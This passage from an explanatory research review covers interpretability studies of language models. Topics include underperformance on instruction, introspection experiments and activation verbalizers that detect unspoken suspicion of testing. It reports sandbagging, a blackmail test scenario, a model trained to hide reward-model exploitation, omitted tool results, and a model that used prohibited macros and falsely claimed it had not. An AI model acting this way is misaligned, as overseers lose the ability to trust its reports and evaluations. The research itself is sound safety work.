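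When a model was told to fail, its heads had fewer connections within their own groups. In Mistral-24B, for example, the average head was connected to 7.0 per cent of all other heads within its group in honest runs and to 5.9 per cent in failing runs. The figure fell by 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points across all four models and all four methods of forming the groups. Rewording the honest instructions never changed it by more than 0.24 points. Telling two of the models to answer at random or to refuse also had little effect.

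The researchers then silenced the heads that had lost the most connections, but only at the position just before the answer. Mistral's accuracy under instructions to fail rose from 24 to 53 per cent, and Qwen3-32B's rose from 27 to 65 per cent. Silencing random heads didn't raise accuracy. Across the four models, silencing the selected heads lowered accuracy under honest instructions by at most 1.25 points.

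So some of these heads help keep right answers out of the output, and the rest of the network can still supply many of those answers. But the heads can be at any depth, and some may only pass on the instruction to fail, so the result doesn't show whether a right answer formed first. Neither does the overlap that Pandey found between the heads involved in instructed lying and those involved in sycophancy. Niyigaba and colleagues also don't claim that the change in connections causes the underperformance.

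### When the right answer is in the reasoning

The clearest cases of a model finding the right answer and then giving a wrong one come from written reasoning, where readers can see the model choose a false message. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used an automated search for prompts that would lower models' scores. In one example, the model's reasoning identifies B as the correct answer, and the model then answers A.

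In that study, all underperformance arose at least partly in the written reasoning. Replacing the reasoning usually restored the right answer, except when models wrote code, where the program could differ from the one described in the reasoning. A model that reasons in writing can solve a problem before deciding what to submit, but a model that has to answer with a single letter must do both in one pass through its layers, so it may not do them in that order.

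Some models wrote that they intended to fail and then submitted the correct answer. They may have planned a wrong answer but not carried out the plan, or the stated intention may have had little effect on which answer they chose.

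## Self-monitoring and unspoken content in deployed models

The monitor in Levelt's model lets a speaker catch a slip such as "sheep" for "goat", but not a lie. A language model with a similar check could catch wording errors, but not a decision to agree that Sydney is Australia's capital.

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models check their replies against what they had meant to say. Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply. When he asked whether the model had meant to say that word, it typically called the word an accident. In other runs, he added a vector for "bread" to the model's activations before the reply. The model then accepted the word as its own more often, and sometimes invented a reason for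 choosing it. Adding the vector only after the reply didn't have a similar effect.

The model's answer therefore depends partly on what its activations contained before the word appeared, not only on whether "bread" fits the conversation. This is the closest parallel to a speaker comparing a word with an intention. But a circuit that registers how strongly the earlier activations predicted the word would be enough to explain the result, and activations can predict a word without representing a message. The model also checked the word a turn later, in response to a question, whereas speakers interrupt themselves unprompted.

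### Noticing an inserted concept

In another experiment, Lindsey told the models that he might insert a "thought" into their activations, and asked whether they detected one. To make a vector for a concept such as bread, he calculated

concept vector = activations for "Tell me about bread" − average activations for the same request about other words

and added it to the residual stream. He counted a success only if the model reported an insertion before naming the concept, since otherwise it could have inferred the insertion from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. With nothing inserted, the standard models reported no insertions in 100 trials.

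In March 2026, Lederman and Mahowald's *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* repeated the test on two large open models, using 821 concepts. The table leaves out incoherent replies. The ranges show how the rates varied with the layer where the researchers inserted the vector.

| Result | Qwen3-235B | Llama-3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an insertion | 3.6–53.9% | 4.3–31.7% |
| Named the right concept | 1.3–13.9% | 0.7–12.9% |
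| "Apple" as a share of wrong names | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The models tended to guess common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever concept Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald had inserted. If detecting an insertion gave a model access to the concept, one would expect its wrong guesses to be close in meaning, such as "cake" for "bread".

When the researchers stopped adding the vector as soon as Qwen began its reply, it detected insertions about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often if the vector had been added in the later layers. Wrong names typically appeared about 12 words into a reply, and right ones after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. The right name therefore seems to come from the vector gradually pulling the reply towards its concept, rather than from detection.

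Some of the detection isn't genuine either. At many layers, the models were as likely to say that another model had received a thought as to say that they had. Even at a layer where Qwen did better, it said in 29 per cent of trials at one setting that it felt as though it had hands. It reported insertions more often than that, so some of the detection is probably real. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that detection held up across varied prompts without false alarms, and attributes it largely to the training that turns a model into an assistant.

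A monitor that worked like this could detect that something was wrong, but not that "sheep" should have been "goat". It might not respond to ordinary mistakes, because in these experiments the researchers introduced the disturbance and told the model to look for it. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had detected the insertion. In the naming experiments, where failures arose without interference, the models' reports of having a word on the tip of the tongue were almost no help in telling which words they recognised.

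The replication also found a possible case of detection that doesn't reach the output. In trials where the models denied an insertion, the logit lens showed that in the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as it was without an insertion. The ratio then fell in the late layers. Insertions lowered this ratio for unrelated questions, so a general tilt towards "yes" doesn't explain the rise. But if the ratio starts at 1 to 10,000, multiplying it by 100 still leaves "no" a hundred times as probable, so the middle layers may have contained evidence for "yes" without ever making it the more probable answer.

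### Turning activations into text

Since models' reports about themselves are unreliable, researchers have looked for ways to read the activations without asking the model. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that Anthropic now uses when it examines new models before release. It trains two modified copies of the model under study, a verbalizer and a reconstructor:

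1. The researchers run the original model on some text and save its vector at one token, usually from a layer about two thirds of the way through.
2. The verbalizer receives this vector in place of a word in a fixed prompt, and writes a few short paragraphs describing it.
3. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces a vector of its own.
4. The researchers measure the squared distance between the two vectors. They train the reconstructor to reduce it, and reward the verbalizer for descriptions that make it small.

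They report the result as

variance explained = 1 − average squared error ÷ average squared error when always guessing the mean vector

A score of 1 would be a perfect reconstruction, and the finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8. The verbalizer writes nonsense without preparation, so the researchers first train both copies on summaries of the text before each token. A penalty then discourages the verbalizer from drifting from that style. A description can score well without being true or even readable.

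The researchers checked some descriptions by editing them. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, reconstructed vectors from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. In roughly half the attempts, the couplet no longer ended in "rabbit", and the most common replacements were "mouse" and "house". The description had evidently identified something that influenced the rhyme.

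### Suspecting a test without saying so

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well only because it suspects a test. In one simulation, the model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test, but a description of its activations contained the phrase "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

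Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's summary of the research, gives figures for other settings. In a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, the descriptions showed signs of suspicion 16 per cent of the time, though the model never voiced any. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, the figure was 26 per cent. It was below 1 per cent in real claude.ai conversations that users had allowed Anthropic to train on.

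Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got such figures by taking 50 random tokens from each transcript and counting the transcript if the description of even one token showed suspicion. They roughly estimated the error rate by applying the method to 50 internal coding sessions. It flagged two, both of which turned out to be conversations about designing tests. The method flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test.

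On the blackmail test, however, the model voiced suspicion more often than the method detected it. The 50 tokens usually missed the few sentences expressing suspicion, and even the descriptions of tokens next to those sentences showed no sign of it. The researchers therefore use the percentages only to compare conditions, not to estimate how often the model believes it is being tested.

They also tested whether the measure responds as it should. It rose when they pushed the activations towards a direction associated with being tested, and fell when they pushed them away from it. Making prompts more realistic also tended to lower it. But Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the measure would respond in the same way if it were picking up information about how artificial a prompt looks or about the format of a benchmark.

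This objection is strongest for SWE-bench. One of the phrases that counted as awareness was "Consistent with swebench task format", but recognising a task's format doesn't require thinking that anyone is marking the answer.

### Errors that reconstruction doesn't catch

The descriptions also contain invented details. The one for the carrot couplet included the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which was not in the prompt. Another, for a text about Korean historical records, named a source that the text didn't mention. Broad themes were more often right than details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

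Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld argue that accurate reconstruction shows only that a description identifies a vector, not that it explains what the vector does. They imagine a description with two claims, that the vector responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim. The second could then be false without lowering the score, as long as its wording doesn't move the reconstructed vector further from the original.

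Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing true claims from a description harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones, though the difference was too noisy to use for verifying individual claims. They tested only claims about the text the model had read, which anyone can check against the transcript. Claims about the model's reasoning or motives, which matter more for safety, are much harder to check.

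*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) scores each claim in a description separately. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the source text from a vector, then has a separate model answer questions about the rebuilt text, which a reader can also inspect. This recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the text's gist than the best earlier method. But it mainly improves the reading of the model's input. A more accurate record of the user's "Sydney" wouldn't show whether the model had privately settled on Canberra.

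In one auditing exercise, the researchers knew the hidden content because they had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its replies, and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI auditor with the new method, but without access to the training data, identified this motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, compared with less than 3 per cent using other tools. The verbalizer started as a copy of the same model, so some of the information may have come from the verbalizer's own weights rather than from the vector it was reading.

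The descriptions also depended on which layer they came from. Those from just before the middle of the network mentioned the scoring system, while those from two thirds of the way through mentioned only particular habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. A description's omission of a motive is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks it.

Anthropic nevertheless increasingly needs such methods, because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

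### Unspoken content and withheld answers

A man who warns his neighbour about a goat can leave out its colour without hiding anything. A model working on a programming problem may likewise represent where the problem came from and have no reason to mention it. Probes have shown that information can be readable in a model without affecting its answer. Even when information does affect the answer, it needn't be an answer itself.

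Another of Lindsey's 2025 experiments shows how unspoken content could be misleading. He asked models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Their activations represented the word more strongly than when he told them not to think about it. In Opus 4 and 4.1, this representation had disappeared by the final layer. Someone who saw only the activations might conclude that late layers had suppressed an answer, although the models had written the sentence they were given.

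A case from Anthropic's testing is closer to a withheld message. Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the tool's different result, despite an instruction to report results accurately. The descriptions referred to deception and to something being incorrect, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers conclude that the model registered the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive. A separate analysis indicated that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied mainly on its own result.

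During training, Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, used a macro in a task that prohibited macros and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. Anyone can see from the code that the line is false, but the evidence that the model meant to mislead the grader comes from the descriptions, which presented the line as a way to do so.

A model that already suspected it was being tested would be withholding an answer if it denied this when asked. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues considered asking such a question after the conversation, but note that the model might answer dishonestly or might realize only then that the conversation looked like a test. Researchers would therefore have to compare a denial with activations from before the question, using a method that can distinguish a belief about being tested from recognition of a familiar format.
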